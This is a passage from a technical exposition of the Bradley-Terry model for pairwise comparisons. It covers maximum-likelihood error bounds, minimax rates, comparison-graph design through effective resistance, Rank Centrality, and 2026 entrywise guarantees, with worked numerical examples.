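The basic bound can be far too loose when some items are linked only through long chains of comparisons, because it divides all the noise by the smallest curvature even though most of the noise lies in other directions. The covariance matrix of g(u*) is the unpenalised Hessian at u*, so the noise in a direction with curvature h has variance h. Directions with little curvature therefore have little noise. Near the truth, dividing the noise by the curvature gives an error with variance h/h² = 1/h.

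The remedy is to measure the error using the graph itself. Write Δ = û − u*, and define the squared *Laplacian norm* as

|Δ|_L² = Δ^T L Δ.

This is the squared error in the estimated utility gap between the two compared items, averaged over the n comparisons. The derivation assumes that every true utility lies within B of zero and that the fitted utilities are restricted to the same range. It has four steps.

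1. **Curvature.** All gaps in û and u* are at most 2B in size, so the logistic function has a slope of at least s'(2B) between them. The formula for monotonicity then gives n s'(2B)|Δ|_L² ≤ (g(û) − g(u*))·Δ. This step uses the bound on both the true and the fitted utilities.

2. **The minimum.** If û lies on the edge of the allowed range, g(û) need not be zero. But u* is also in the range, so moving from û towards u* is allowed and cannot lower the loss. It follows that g(û)·Δ ≤ 0, and therefore n s'(2B)|Δ|_L² ≤ −g(u*)·Δ.

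3. **Matching the norms.** Let L† be the pseudo-inverse of L, which undoes L on vectors that sum to zero. On a connected graph, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives −g(u*)·Δ ≤ √(g(u*)^T L† g(u*)) × |Δ|_L. Dividing by |Δ|_L shows that the error is at most √(g(u*)^T L† g(u*)) / (n s'(2B)).

4. **Average noise.** Independence again removes the cross terms. A comparison of i and j contributes s'(u*_i − u*_j) (e_i − e_j)^T L† (e_i − e_j) to the average of g(u*)^T L† g(u*). Replacing s' with its maximum of 1/4 and adding up gives at most (n/4) × trace(L†L) = n(d − 1)/4.

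Squaring the bound from step 3 and inserting this average yields

average of |Δ|_L² ≤ (d − 1) / (4n s'(2B)²).

The shape of the graph has dropped out. Even on a badly connected graph, the model estimates the gaps between compared items well on average. The graph matters again when one asks about the utilities themselves. Since Δ sums to zero, |Δ|_L² ≥ λ_2|Δ|², where λ_2 is the algebraic connectivity of L, so

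average of |Δ|² ≤ (d − 1) / (4n λ_2 s'(2B)²).

If one person's mood affected several answers, for example, those answers would not be independent, and their noise would partly add up instead of cancelling. The derivation also requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the answers.

### The theorem of Shah and colleagues

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for a broader family of models. Item i beats item j with probability F((u_i − u_j)/σ), where F is a known function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and σ is a known noise scale. The model is Bradley-Terry when F is the logistic function and Thurstone's when F is the normal distribution function. They assume a connected graph, pairs fixed in advance, independent answers, and true utilities that sum to zero and lie between −B and B for a known B. They estimate the utilities by maximum likelihood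 within the same range.

Two numbers describe F. The first, γ, is the smallest curvature of −log F between −2B/σ and 2B/σ, and must be positive. The second is

ζ = (largest slope of F between 0 and 2B/σ) / [F(2B/σ)(1 − F(2B/σ))].

For some constant C that depends on neither the data nor the model, their theorem says that

average of |Δ|_L² ≤ C (ζ²/γ²) σ² d/n,

and that, for every t ≥ 1, the probability that |Δ|_L² exceeds t times a bound of this form is at most e^(−t). Dividing by λ_2 gives the corresponding results for |Δ|². The statement about probabilities is a real addition, since a bound on the average only implies that the error exceeds t times that bound with probability at most 1/t.

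These formulas are best taken from the 2016 journal version, which has ζ²/γ² throughout. The 2015 preprint has ζ/γ in its bounds on the average error, even though its proof derives them from a probability bound with ζ²/γ². The journal version's numerical example still needs correcting. For Bradley-Terry with B = σ = 1, it gives γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43, but the paper's own definitions give γ = s'(2) = 0.105 and ζ = 0.25/0.105 = 2.38.

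For Bradley-Terry, ζ can be replaced by 1, because it enters the proof as an upper limit on F'/[F(1 − F)], and this ratio is always 1 for the logistic function. Bong and Rinaldo make this replacement when they compare their result with the theorem. With σ = 1, the bound then depends on B through 1/s'(2B)², as in the four-step derivation.

### Twenty items and 1,900 comparisons

Suppose people make 1,900 comparisons among the same 20 items, spaced evenly from −1 to 1 so that B = 1. In one design, they compare each of the 190 pairs ten times. In the other, they compare only the 19 pairs of neighbours, 100 times each.

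We can check the bounds against the variance that the Fisher information predicts. Near u*, the loss is almost quadratic, so û − u* is approximately −H†g(u*), where H† is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian at u*. Since g(u*) has covariance H, the error has covariance H†HH† = H†. The trace of H† is therefore the predicted total squared error. The table shows the typical error per item.

| | All pairs, 10 times each | Neighbours only, 100 times each |
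|---|---|---|
| Basic bound | 0.33 | 27 |
| Bound through the Laplacian norm | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Fisher information | 0.15 | 0.37 |

When people compare all pairs equally often, L has the same eigenvalue in every direction that keeps the sum fixed, and the two bounds coincide. They are about 2.2 times the Fisher prediction, or 4.8 times in squared error, which is good enough for planning a study to within a small factor. The bounds exceed the prediction because they assume that every comparison has the noise of an even contest and the curvature of the most lopsided one.

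The Laplacian norm makes the bound for the chain of neighbours nine times smaller, but the resulting 3.0 is still useless, because no two numbers between −1 and 1 differ by more than 2. Dividing by λ_2 in the last step of the derivation treats every direction as if it were the worst one. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the worst-case squared error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all the non-zero eigenvalues of L, divided by n. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, confirm one direction of this conjecture with sharper lower bounds.

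The Fisher prediction is an approximation, but Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that it governs the error when there are many items and the graph is well connected. They treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which a comparison with true gap t has conductance s'(t). The effective resistance between items i and j, written R_ij, is then exactly the Fisher variance of their estimated gap. If the utilities have a bounded range and the second-smallest eigenvalue λ_2(H) of the Hessian grows faster than (log d)², then with probability at least 1 − 1/d² the error in every gap is at most a constant times

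√(R_ij log d) + (log d)² / λ_2(H).

The constant grows with the utility range. The first term is specific to the pair, while the second depends on the whole graph. The second term arises because the loss is not exactly quadratic. Earlier results of this kind required items to have similar numbers of comparisons, or other conditions that are hard to check. Han and colleagues show that when the first term is sufficiently larger than the second, the error in a chosen gap, divided by √R_ij, is approximately normal. This still holds when the fitted utilities replace the unknown true ones in R_ij, which justifies using ordinary error bars.

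In the design with all pairs, the standard error is about 0.24 for the gap between the best and worst items and about 0.21 for the gap between the two middle items. The true gap between the best and worst items is 2, and a 95% interval for it would extend about 0.46 either way. The bound through λ_2 does not distinguish between these two gaps.

### The cost of a wide utility range

The factor 1/s'(2B)² makes the bound deteriorate quickly as the range of utilities widens.

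| B | Chance that an item at B beats one at −B | Bound on squared error, relative to B near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 88% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 200 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 10,000 |

When B is large, increasing it by 1 multiplies the bound by about 55. Part of this growth is real, since lopsided comparisons contain little information. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error is infinite if B can be arbitrarily large. But the derivation exaggerates the growth, because a comparison with a wide gap has little noise as well as little curvature. If every comparison had a gap of 2B, the Fisher variance would grow only like 1/s'(2B), which at B = 3 means a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Most comparisons in a real dataset also have much narrower gaps than the widest one.

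Bong and Rinaldo do not assume a bound on the utilities. They point out that analysts rarely know B, and that in a large online game the best players may be vastly better than the worst. Without a bound, no positive curvature constant is guaranteed to hold between û and u*.

Their solution is to change how they measure distance. They replace each item's error x with

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1).

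For small errors, h(x) is about x/2, so h(x)² behaves like an ordinary squared error. For large errors, h(x)² grows only in proportion to |x|. The logistic loss is similarly curved near its minimum and nearly straight far away. Measured in h, the average loss therefore still rises at a guaranteed rate in every direction, and the rest of the proof can follow Shah and colleagues.

Their bound uses the Hessian at u* in place of B. It requires λ_2(H) to be at least a constant times √(v log d), where v is the largest number of comparisons for any item. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/d, a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists and

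Σ h(û_i − u*_i)² ≤ C κ t d / λ_2(H).

Here κ is the largest ratio of v^T L v to v^T H v/n over vectors v whose entries are not all equal. It is at most 1/s'(R), where R is the widest true gap between any two items that people compared, so the gap between the best and worst items does not matter if nobody compared them.

This makes a large difference when people compare only items of similar quality. Suppose that d items are evenly spaced between −B and B and that people compare those within W places of each other. The bound of Shah and colleagues contains the factor e^(4B), while Bong and Rinaldo's contains e^(4BW/d). With 100 items, B = 3 and W = 10, the factors are about 163,000 and 3.3. In simulations with 100 items and five comparisons per compared pair, Bong and Rinaldo's bound followed the measured error more closely as B and W changed.

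When the right-hand side is large, the result bounds the sum of the absolute errors rather than the squared errors, which is a weaker guarantee. The condition on λ_2(H) is generally stricter than necessary for a finite estimate to exist. Comparing only similar items also requires knowing roughly where they rank beforehand. Bong and Rinaldo suggest that online systems can learn this as they go, but their theorem does not cover designs that depend on earlier answers.

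### A penalty chosen for ranking

A small total error can hide a large error in one item, which matters to someone who wants to pick the best ten. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore bound the largest error of any item. In their model, each pair enters the comparison graph at random with the same probability, and people compare every chosen pair equally often. Let N be the expected number of comparisons per item. When the loss is a sum over comparisons, their penalty is

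c = constant × √(N log d).

(Their formula looks different because they average over repeated comparisons of the same pair.) This is also roughly the size of the largest entry in g(u*). An item's number of wins typically deviates from its expected value by up to √N/2, and the largest such deviation among d items is greater by a factor of about √(2 log d). For utilities of ordinary size, the penalty's pull on an item is therefore about as strong as the largest chance deviation that any item is likely to have.

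With this penalty and a fixed utility range, the largest error in the strengths e^(u_i), relative to the largest strength, is at most a constant times √(log d / N). If this error is less than half the relative difference in strength between the items ranked K and K + 1, the method picks the top K correctly. For wider ranges, Chen and colleagues divide the penalty by the utility range, and their error bound grows with the square of the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest.

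The proof has to separate the randomness in one item's comparison results from the errors in the other items' estimates, which the fit mixes together. Chen and colleagues do this with a *leave-one-out* argument. For each item, they consider a second fit that replaces the actual results of that item's comparisons with their expected values. This fit is independent of the randomness in those results, yet close to the real fit because only a small share of the data has changed. They track the estimates through the steps of gradient descent and rely on the penalty to make it converge. They left open whether the penalty was necessary for the result or only for the proof.

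Later work indicates that the penalty was needed only for the proof. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) obtains the same rate without a penalty when people compare every pair. Han and colleagues report that Chen, Gao and Zhang (2022) did the same for random graphs that are barely dense enough to be connected.

The ranking penalty can be a poor choice for estimating the utilities themselves. Chen and colleagues set the constant to 2 in their simulations. For the 20 items with ten comparisons per pair, this gives c ≈ 48, against a curvature of about 42. The penalty would shrink the utilities by more than half and raise the typical error from 0.15 to about 0.33. The order of the items would barely change, since all the utilities shrink by a similar factor, but the predicted win rates would be much too close to 50%.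 When win rates matter, tuning c on held-out comparisons is safer. The form of the penalty seems to matter less than its size. For the 2025 Major League Baseball season, Glickman found that a tuned phantom player gave nearly the same team strengths as a ridge penalty.

### The bias from a tight limit

Restricting the fit to utilities between −B and B, as Shah and colleagues do, also biases the estimates. If an item's true utility is exactly B, chance can push its estimate below B but not above it, so the estimate is too low on average. Likewise, the estimate for an item at −B is too high on average. Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets, each with five comparisons per pair among 25 items whose utilities were evenly spaced from −1 to 1. On average, the standard estimate with B = 1 underrated the best items and overrated the worst. They see this as a fairness problem because the same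 players or students would lose out every time.

They prove that, with k comparisons per pair, the largest bias of any item can be at least a constant times 1/√(dk). An item's typical random error is of the same order, so the bias is not negligible. Collecting more data shrinks both at the same rate, but averaging the estimates from many similar datasets would remove only the random error.

Removing the limit makes the average squared error infinite, because an item can win all its comparisons and get an infinite estimate. Wang and colleagues instead widen the limit from B to a larger number A, and call the result the *stretched* estimate. Its bias is at most a constant times (log d + log k)/(dk), and its squared error still shrinks at the best possible rate. In the simulation, widening the limit from 1 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias.

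With enough data, any limit A greater than B is enough, because the unrestricted estimates are all within roughly 1/√(dk) of the truth, apart from logarithmic factors, and so rarely reach a limit a fixed distance beyond the true utilities. The remaining bias arises because the loss is not exactly quadratic, and it is about the square of the random error.

The four-step derivation does not account for this. If the limit on the fitted utilities were 2 instead of 1, step 1 would use s'(4) instead of s'(2), and the bound on the squared error would be 35 times larger. The actual error would hardly change, because û almost never goes near the wider limit. A sharper proof first shows that û is probably close to u*, then uses only the curvature near u*.

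## The best possible rates and the choice of pairs

The bounds so far show how accurate maximum likelihood is. Another method might reach the same accuracy with fewer comparisons, and a better choice of pairs might help more than a better method. To find out whether a better method exists, statisticians study the *minimax rate*, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve with a given amount of data.

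### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose people compare two items 100 times. If the utilities are equal, the first item wins 50 times on average. If its utility is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 times on average. The standard deviation is about 5 wins in both cases, so the results overlap so much that even the best rule for telling the two cases apart is wrong about 31% of the time. An estimate within 0.1 of the true utility gap would be enough to tell them apart. Any method must therefore miss the gap by at least 0.1 at least 31% of the time in one of the two cases.

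With d items, the same argument needs many candidate utility vectors that are far apart but produce similar data. Shah and colleagues build them from binary codes. For 100 items, their lemma gives more than 15,000 codes, any two of which differ in at least 10 of the 100 places, and the number of codes grows exponentially with d. They turn each code into a utility vector by stretching it along the eigenvectors of the Laplacian L, most strongly in the directions where the comparisons are least informative. The distance between any two of these vectors in the Laplacian norm is then at most δ and at least a fixed fraction of δ, and they can choose δ.

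The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how easily data distinguish two candidates. Under Bradley-Terry, one comparison contributes at most an eighth of the squared difference between the gaps that the two candidates assign to the pair, because the curvature of the loss for one comparison never exceeds 1/4. The total over n comparisons is therefore at most nδ²/8. *Fano's inequality* then says that if there are M candidates and no two have a divergence above β, any method picks the wrong one with probability at least

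1 − (β + log 2) / log M.

Since log M grows in proportion to d, δ² can be as large as a small constant times d/n before the data separate the candidates. For their broader family of models, Shah and colleagues conclude that every method has true utilities for which

average of |Δ|_L² ≥ c σ² d / (ζ n),

where σ and ζ are the noise scale and the constant from their upper bound. The number of comparisons must be large enough for all the candidates to fit between −B and B. The constant c that comes out of the proof is below 0.0001, so the result shows how the error scales and says little about its size.

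### Where the bounds meet and where they do not

The upper bound in the Laplacian norm also scales as d/n. Maximum likelihood is therefore optimal in this norm on every connected graph, up to a factor that depends on the noise and the utility range.

With the noise and range held fixed, Shah and colleagues bound the error in ordinary squared distance below by a constant times max(d², 1/λ_2)/n and above by a constant times d/(λ_2 n). These bounds can differ by a factor of up to d. The eigenvalues of L always sum to 2, so λ_2 can be at most about 1/d. When it is that large, the two bounds match up to a constant factor, and no other choice of pairs can improve the error by more than a constant factor.

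Shah and colleagues also solve an easier problem, in which people report the size of each gap as a number with Gaussian noise. There the worst-case squared error is exactly of the order of the sum of 1/λ over the non-zero eigenvalues, divided by n. This led them to conjecture that comparisons obey the same rule. The table gives their bounds for six graphs and the sum in the conjecture. All entries omit the factor 1/n, and the bounds also omit constants.

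| Comparison graph | Lower bound | Upper bound | Sum of 1/λ for large d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every pair | d² | d² | d²/2 |
| Star: one item against all others | d² | d² | d² |
| Hypercube | d² | d² log d | d²/2 |
| Square grid | d² | d³ | of order d² log d |
| Barbell: two complete halves, one link | d³ | d⁴ | d³/16 |
| Chain: neighbours only | d³ | d⁴ | d³/6 |

If the conjecture is right, the hypercube is as good as the complete graph, even though each item is compared with only log₂ d others, and the square grid is worse by a logarithmic factor. The chain and the barbell are bad whether or not the conjecture is right.

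### The error of a single difference

A total over all items does not show how well the data determine one particular gap. Effective resistance does. Treat each comparison as a one-ohm resistor that joins two items, and let r_ij be the resistance of the whole network between items i and j. In matrix form,

r_ij = (e_i − e_j)^T (nL)† (e_i − e_j).

When utilities are nearly equal, the Fisher variance of the estimated gap is about 4r_ij, because the logistic function s has slope 1/4 at zero. When utilities are unequal, the variance is R_ij from the bound of Han and colleagues, where a comparison between two items whose utilities differ by t has resistance 1/s'(t).

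Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, uses the laws of circuits to calculate such errors. Resistances in series add, and so do the conductances of parallel paths. Connecting another resistor to a circuit never increases the resistance between any two points, so an extra comparison never increases the Fisher variance of any gap.

Suppose people make 900 comparisons among 10 items. If the items form a chain and people compare each of the 9 neighbouring pairs 100 times, each link has a resistance of 1/100, so the resistance between the ends is 0.09. If people instead compare all 45 pairs 20 times each, the resistance between any two items is 2/(10 × 20) = 0.01. When the utilities are nearly equal, the standard error of the estimated gap between two items is √(4 × resistance), which is 0.6 for the ends of the chain and 0.2 for any two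 items in the second design.

| Design, 900 comparisons | Largest resistance | Standard error of that gap | Typical error per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Star | 0.020 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Ring | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Barbell | 0.042 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Chain | 0.090 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Neighbours in the chain have a resistance of 0.01, the same as in the complete graph. The average resistance over all the comparisons made is (d − 1)/n on every connected graph, which is 0.01 here. This is why the bound in the Laplacian norm does not depend on the shape of the graph. A poor design worsens the estimates only for pairs that people rarely or never compared.

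Chen proves that, given enough comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates every gap with an error close to the *Cramér-Rao bound*, the smallest possible variance for an unbiased estimate. This holds up to logarithmic factors, some smaller terms and a factor that depends on the widest gap between items that people compared. The result doesn't require a limit on the gap between the best and worst items.

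### The minimax rate with many comparisons per pair

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, look for matching upper and lower bounds when people compare every linked pair k times and k is large. They measure the angle between the estimated and true vectors of strengths, p_i = e^(u_i), because multiplying all the strengths by a constant changes nothing in the model. Their result is that the best possible average of the squared sine of this angle is, up to a constant factor,

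trace(L_γ†) / (k |p|²),

where L_γ is the Laplacian in which the link between i and j has weight 1/(p_i + p_j)². If all the strengths are equal, this is proportional to the average effective resistance between pairs. The lower bound is demanding, since it applies even to a method that already knows the strengths to within about 1/√k.

A simple method reaches the rate. It estimates u_i − u_j for each pair by the logarithm of the ratio of i's wins to j's wins, then fits utilities to these estimates by least squares, giving more weight to less noisy estimates. For a true gap t, the variance of the log ratio is about 1/(k s'(t)), so the weights play the same role as the curvature in maximum likelihood. If one item wins every comparison in a pair, the logarithm is infinite, so the method replaces the other item's zero wins with half a win. This works when few pairs need it, but Chen notes that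 least squares fails in practice as well as in theory when people compare most pairs only once or twice.

The formula of Hendrickx and colleagues, as printed, can't hold with constants that are independent of the strengths, although they state that it does. For two items with strengths 1 and 100, a direct calculation gives a squared sine of about 0.010/k, while the formula gives 0.51/k. The Fisher information leads to a matrix with the same off-diagonal entries, −1/(p_i + p_j)², but with a different diagonal, so that the matrix sends p, rather than the constant vector, to zero. The two versions agree up to a constant factor when the strengths are of similar size.

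### Choosing the pairs

The complete graph is a safe design for a few dozen items. For 1,000 items it has 499,500 pairs, so comparing each pair even once may be impractical. Shah and colleagues recommend an *expander* in such cases, a graph with few links per item but no bottleneck. Random graphs usually have this property. With 10 opponents per item, 1,000 items need only 5,000 comparisons, and the error scales with d and n as it does for the complete graph.

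The star needs even fewer pairs, but its precision depends on the utility of the central item. If that utility is 3 above all the others, the slope of the win probability in each comparison is 0.045, instead of 0.25 for items of equal utility, and the same precision takes 5.5 times as many comparisons. An item of middling utility is a better centre, if it can be identified in advance.

Sometimes people can sensibly compare only similar items, such as players of about the same strength. Suppose d items stand in a row and people compare each pair within r places of each other once. The resistance between the two ends is the sum of two parts, about d/r³ from the length of the row and about 1/r from the few links at each end. Once r exceeds √d, the second part is larger, and distant items are almost as easy to compare as near ones. With 10,000 items, comparing each with the 100 on either side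 is roughly enough for this to happen, which Chen calls surprising. Chen proves the result for maximum likelihood when each pair has many comparisons, but for the sparsest data only for a method that fits overlapping stretches of the row separately and then aligns them.

Shah and colleagues show that asking people to pick the best of m items, instead of the better of two, changes only the constant in the error rate. For a fixed m, the total squared error still scales as d²/n at best. They also ran three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers per task, and assigned each worker one of five comparison graphs at random. The complete graph generally had the lowest error and the chain the highest.

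### Comparing or scoring

The same theory helps decide whether to ask people for comparisons or numerical scores. Suppose people score each item n/d times, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_c. The squared error per item is then σ_c² d/n. Shah and colleagues find that if people instead make n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, under Thurstone's model with noise σ, the error per item lies between two constants times σ² d/n. The constants depend on σ and B but not on d or n. Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate as data accumulate, and scores gain no growing advantage even though each comparison gives only a single bit. Which format is better depends only on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the items are.

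The constants in these bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point between comparisons and scores, but the Fisher information locates it when utilities are nearly equal. The error is then about 0.79σ² d/n for comparisons and σ_c² d/n for scores, so comparisons are more accurate if σ is below 1.13σ_c. If people compared two items by silently scoring both and subtracting, σ would be 1.41σ_c and scores would be more accurate. With equal numbers of answers, comparing directly therefore has to remove at least 20% of that noise for comparisons to be the better choice. Wider utility gaps favour scores because they make comparisons less informative.

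The evidence that comparing removes this much noise is mixed. In the 2015 preprint's data on seven tasks, direct comparisons of city distances were wrong 17% of the time, against 20% for orderings derived from numbers. That difference is far smaller than the one Shah, Parekh and colleagues reported in 2014. For taglines, disagreement was slightly higher among people who compared (44%) than among people who scored (42%). But comparing was quicker in every task, taking between 44% and 73% of the time that scoring took.

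In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also fitted utilities to the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. *Kendall's tau* measures how well an order agrees with the true order and is 1 when the two match exactly.

| Task | Squared error per item: comparing | Scoring | Kendall's tau: comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano tones | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
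| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks. On squared error, the two formats tied within the margin of error in the spelling task. The theory would predict this, since their raw noise was most similar in that task.

### The worst single item

A small total error does not guarantee that the top K items are identified correctly, as Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh point out in *Spectral MLE* (2015). If the squared errors of 100 items add up to 1, each utility may be off by 0.1, or one may be off by 1 and the rest exact. To guarantee the correct top K, the largest error must stay below half the gap in utility between the Kth and (K + 1)th items, so halving that gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

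Most of the theory assumes the same kind of random comparison graph as the analysis of the ranking penalty. If each pair of the d items is compared with probability p, the graph is very likely to be connected once dp exceeds log d, which is about 7 opponents per item when there are 1,000 items. With N comparisons per item, the worst error is then of order √(log d / N), not much larger than the typical error of order 1/√N. For 1,000 items the ratio is less than 3, apart from constants.

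Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a formula for each item's error in these graphs:

û_i − u*_i ≈ (observed wins of i − expected wins of i) / Σ_j n_ij s'(u*_i − u*_j).

The numerator is the chance variation in the item's own comparison results, and the denominator is the curvature of the log-likelihood from those comparisons. The errors in its opponents' estimated utilities largely cancel. Gao and colleagues prove this by extending the leave-one-out argument to leave out two items at a time.

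The formula is accurate only when the graph is well connected. In the complete design with 10 items and 900 comparisons, it gives a standard error of 0.15 per item when utilities are nearly equal, close to the exact value of 0.13 from the Fisher information. For an item at the end of the chain, it gives 0.20, but the Fisher value is 0.34 because the error in the estimate of the item's only neighbour carries over to its own.

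### Rank Centrality

The main alternative to maximum likelihood is *Rank Centrality*, introduced by Negahban, Oh and Shah. It uses a random walk from item to item. Each step picks one of the current item's comparisons at random and moves to the opponent if the opponent won. The walk stays put more often at items with few comparisons, so that items with many don't distort it. The long-run share of time spent at each item estimates its strength, and the logarithm of that share, after centring, estimates its utility.

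This works because the flows from i to j and from j to i are equal when the walker's shares are proportional to the true strengths. Both flows are then proportional to p_i × p_j/(p_i + p_j), so the shares stay constant and are the *stationary distribution* of the walk.

In the example with three items and thirty comparisons, A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons and C in 9 of 10, and B beats C in 7 of 10. In the long run, the walker spends 65% of the time at A, 26% at B and 9% at C. These shares give utilities of +0.97, +0.05 and −1.02, against +0.97, 0 and −0.97 from maximum likelihood. B is no longer exactly in the middle because Rank Centrality depends on which items beat which, while maximum likelihood uses only each item's total wins once the pairs are fixed.

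On random graphs with a bounded utility range, maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality both reach the best possible rate for the total error and for the worst item's error. Gao and colleagues show that only maximum likelihood also reaches the best possible constant for the total squared error. Rank Centrality weights each result by the combined strength of the two items, which is inefficient unless all the items are about equally strong. With many items evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the formulas of Gao and colleagues imply that Rank Centrality has about 9% more squared error than maximum likelihood. With items from −2 to 2, it has about 50% more, and the extra error falls mostly on the weak items.

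An even simpler method is enough to find the top K items without estimating their utilities: count each item's wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2018) shows that this is optimal up to constant factors, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Zermelo's objection to counting wins still applies when some items have been compared more often, or with stronger items, than others.

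### Two theorems from October 2026

Real comparison graphs are rarely so regular. Public leaderboards, for example, collect far more votes on some pairs than on others. Earlier bounds on the worst item's error handled this badly. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) gives a bound that depends on the ratio of the largest number of comparisons for an item to the smallest. Extra comparisons among popular items could therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they add information.

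Two papers dated 6 October 2026 remove this ratio. Below, λ = nλ_2 is the algebraic connectivity measured in comparisons instead of shares, and w is the utility range. For the 10 items and 900 comparisons, λ is 200 in the complete graph and 9.8 in the chain.

Han and colleagues' bound on the error in each gap, given earlier, is the sum of a resistance term and a connectivity term. To prove it, they first replace the loss with its quadratic approximation at the true utilities. The minimizer of that approximation is linear in the random noise in the answers, and its error in the gap between two items depends on the resistance between them. They then bound the distance from this minimizer to the minimizer of the actual loss, which produces the connectivity term.

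They also show that the second term sometimes reflects a real error. Suppose two items have utilities log 2 and −log 2, and many others have utility zero. People compare each of the first two with each of the others L times and make no other comparisons. The estimated gap between the two has a standard deviation of 3/√((d − 2)L) and a bias of about 3/(4L). Adding items reduces the standard deviation but not the bias, because each new item adds another poorly estimated utility. With L = 100 and 14,400 other items, the bias of 0.0075 is tiny in absolute terms but three times the standard deviation, so an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 15% of the time.

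*Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) bounds every item's error in terms of connectivity λ alone, for both MLE and Rank Centrality. Adding comparisons cannot lower λ or, therefore, weaken the guarantee.

To prove their bound for maximum likelihood, Yang and Ma consider the group of items whose errors exceed the median error by more than some threshold. At the fitted utilities, expected wins equal observed wins, so an overestimated group must have won more comparisons against the rest than its true utilities predict. In a graph with connectivity λ, any group of up to half the items has at least λ/2 comparisons per member with the other items, which limits how much the group can gain from luck. They show that raising the threshold by a constant times e^w √(log d / λ) removes at least three quarters of the group. With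 1,000 items, the group shrinks from at most 500 to 125, 31, 7, 1 and then none. The number of steps grows like log d, which accounts for the extra logarithm in their bound.

| | Han and colleagues | Yang and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds the error of | each gap | each item |
| Methods | maximum likelihood | maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality |
| Connectivity required | λ grows faster than (log d)², with w bounded | λ ≥ C e^(2w) log d |
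| Bound, up to a constant | e^w √(r_ij log d) + e^(2w) (log d)² / λ | e^w (log d)^1.5 / √λ |
| Error bars | yes, where the resistance term dominates | no |
| Pairs chosen after seeing answers | no | yes, in one round |

Since r_ij is at most 2/λ, the bound of Han and colleagues is sharper by a factor of about log d once λ exceeds (log d)³, which is 330 for 1,000 items. It can be much sharper for pairs with many short paths between them. Yang and Ma's theorem needs less connectivity and applies to three or more items, while the bound of Han and colleagues holds only when d is large enough. Neither result gives a usable constant. Both bounds also weaken quickly as the range w widens. At w = 4, the factor e^w is 55 and e^(2w) is about 3,000.

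The two new theorems improve most clearly on earlier results when some pairs are more likely to enter the graph than others. If the most likely pair is ten times as likely as the least likely, a 2024 theorem by Yang and others for plain maximum likelihood requires the expected number of opponents, calculated at the lowest probability, to exceed a constant times 10,000 (log d)². The new theorems require only about (log d)² and log d respectively, however uneven the probabilities are.

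Yang and Ma also allow an adversary to choose some of the comparisons. People first make comparisons on a fixed graph that already meets the connectivity condition. The adversary sees their answers, and possibly the true utilities, and can then request any number of further comparisons between any pairs. The estimator uses all the answers, with no record of which comparisons the adversary added. The bound still holds, with λ calculated from the final graph. The adversary gains little by singling out a group of items whose early results were skewed by chance, because the proof bounds the chance error for every possible group at once. Reweighting the comparisons, which the 2024 paper used as a defence, is unnecessary.

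The adversary cannot delete or falsify answers, and must choose all the extra comparisons before seeing any of their results. The theorem therefore does not cover systems that use the latest answer to pick each new pair, as many online rankings do.

To check that connectivity matters more than the number of comparisons, Yang and Ma resampled human votes on 30 language models from the leaderboard LMArena. They compared two designs that started from the same kind of random graph, with 10 comparisons per model. The first then added comparisons only within fixed groups of three models, while the second added random pairings across all 30. Both designs ended with 1,650 comparisons, or 110 per model, but the median λ was 8 for the first and 95 for the second. Over 200 trials, both methods gave utilities closer to a reference fit on held-out votes when the added pairings were random.

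Connectivity can also understate the accuracy that is possible. In the row of 10,000 items where people compare each item once with the 100 on each side, λ is about 0.03, so neither theorem applies. Yet the resistance between the two ends is roughly 0.05, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.45 if the compared items have similar utilities. Chen's 2023 paper left open whether maximum likelihood achieves this error with one comparison per pair, and the October theorems do not settle it.

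## What happens to the utilities when one comparison changes

Suppose that one of B's wins over A in the three-item example was recorded incorrectly, and A actually won 8 of their comparisons instead of 7. With c = 1, refitting moves the utilities of A, B and C from 0.80, 0 and −0.80 to 0.96, −0.14 and −0.82. A's utility rises and B's falls, as expected. C's utility also falls slightly, although none of its results changed, mainly because its three wins over B are now wins over a weaker item.

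*Score monotonicity* means that changing a comparison in an item's favour never lowers that item's fitted utility. A monotone gradient map helps to prove this but does not imply it, because it is a property of the loss for a single dataset, and changing a comparison changes the dataset.

### Why a better result raises an item's utility

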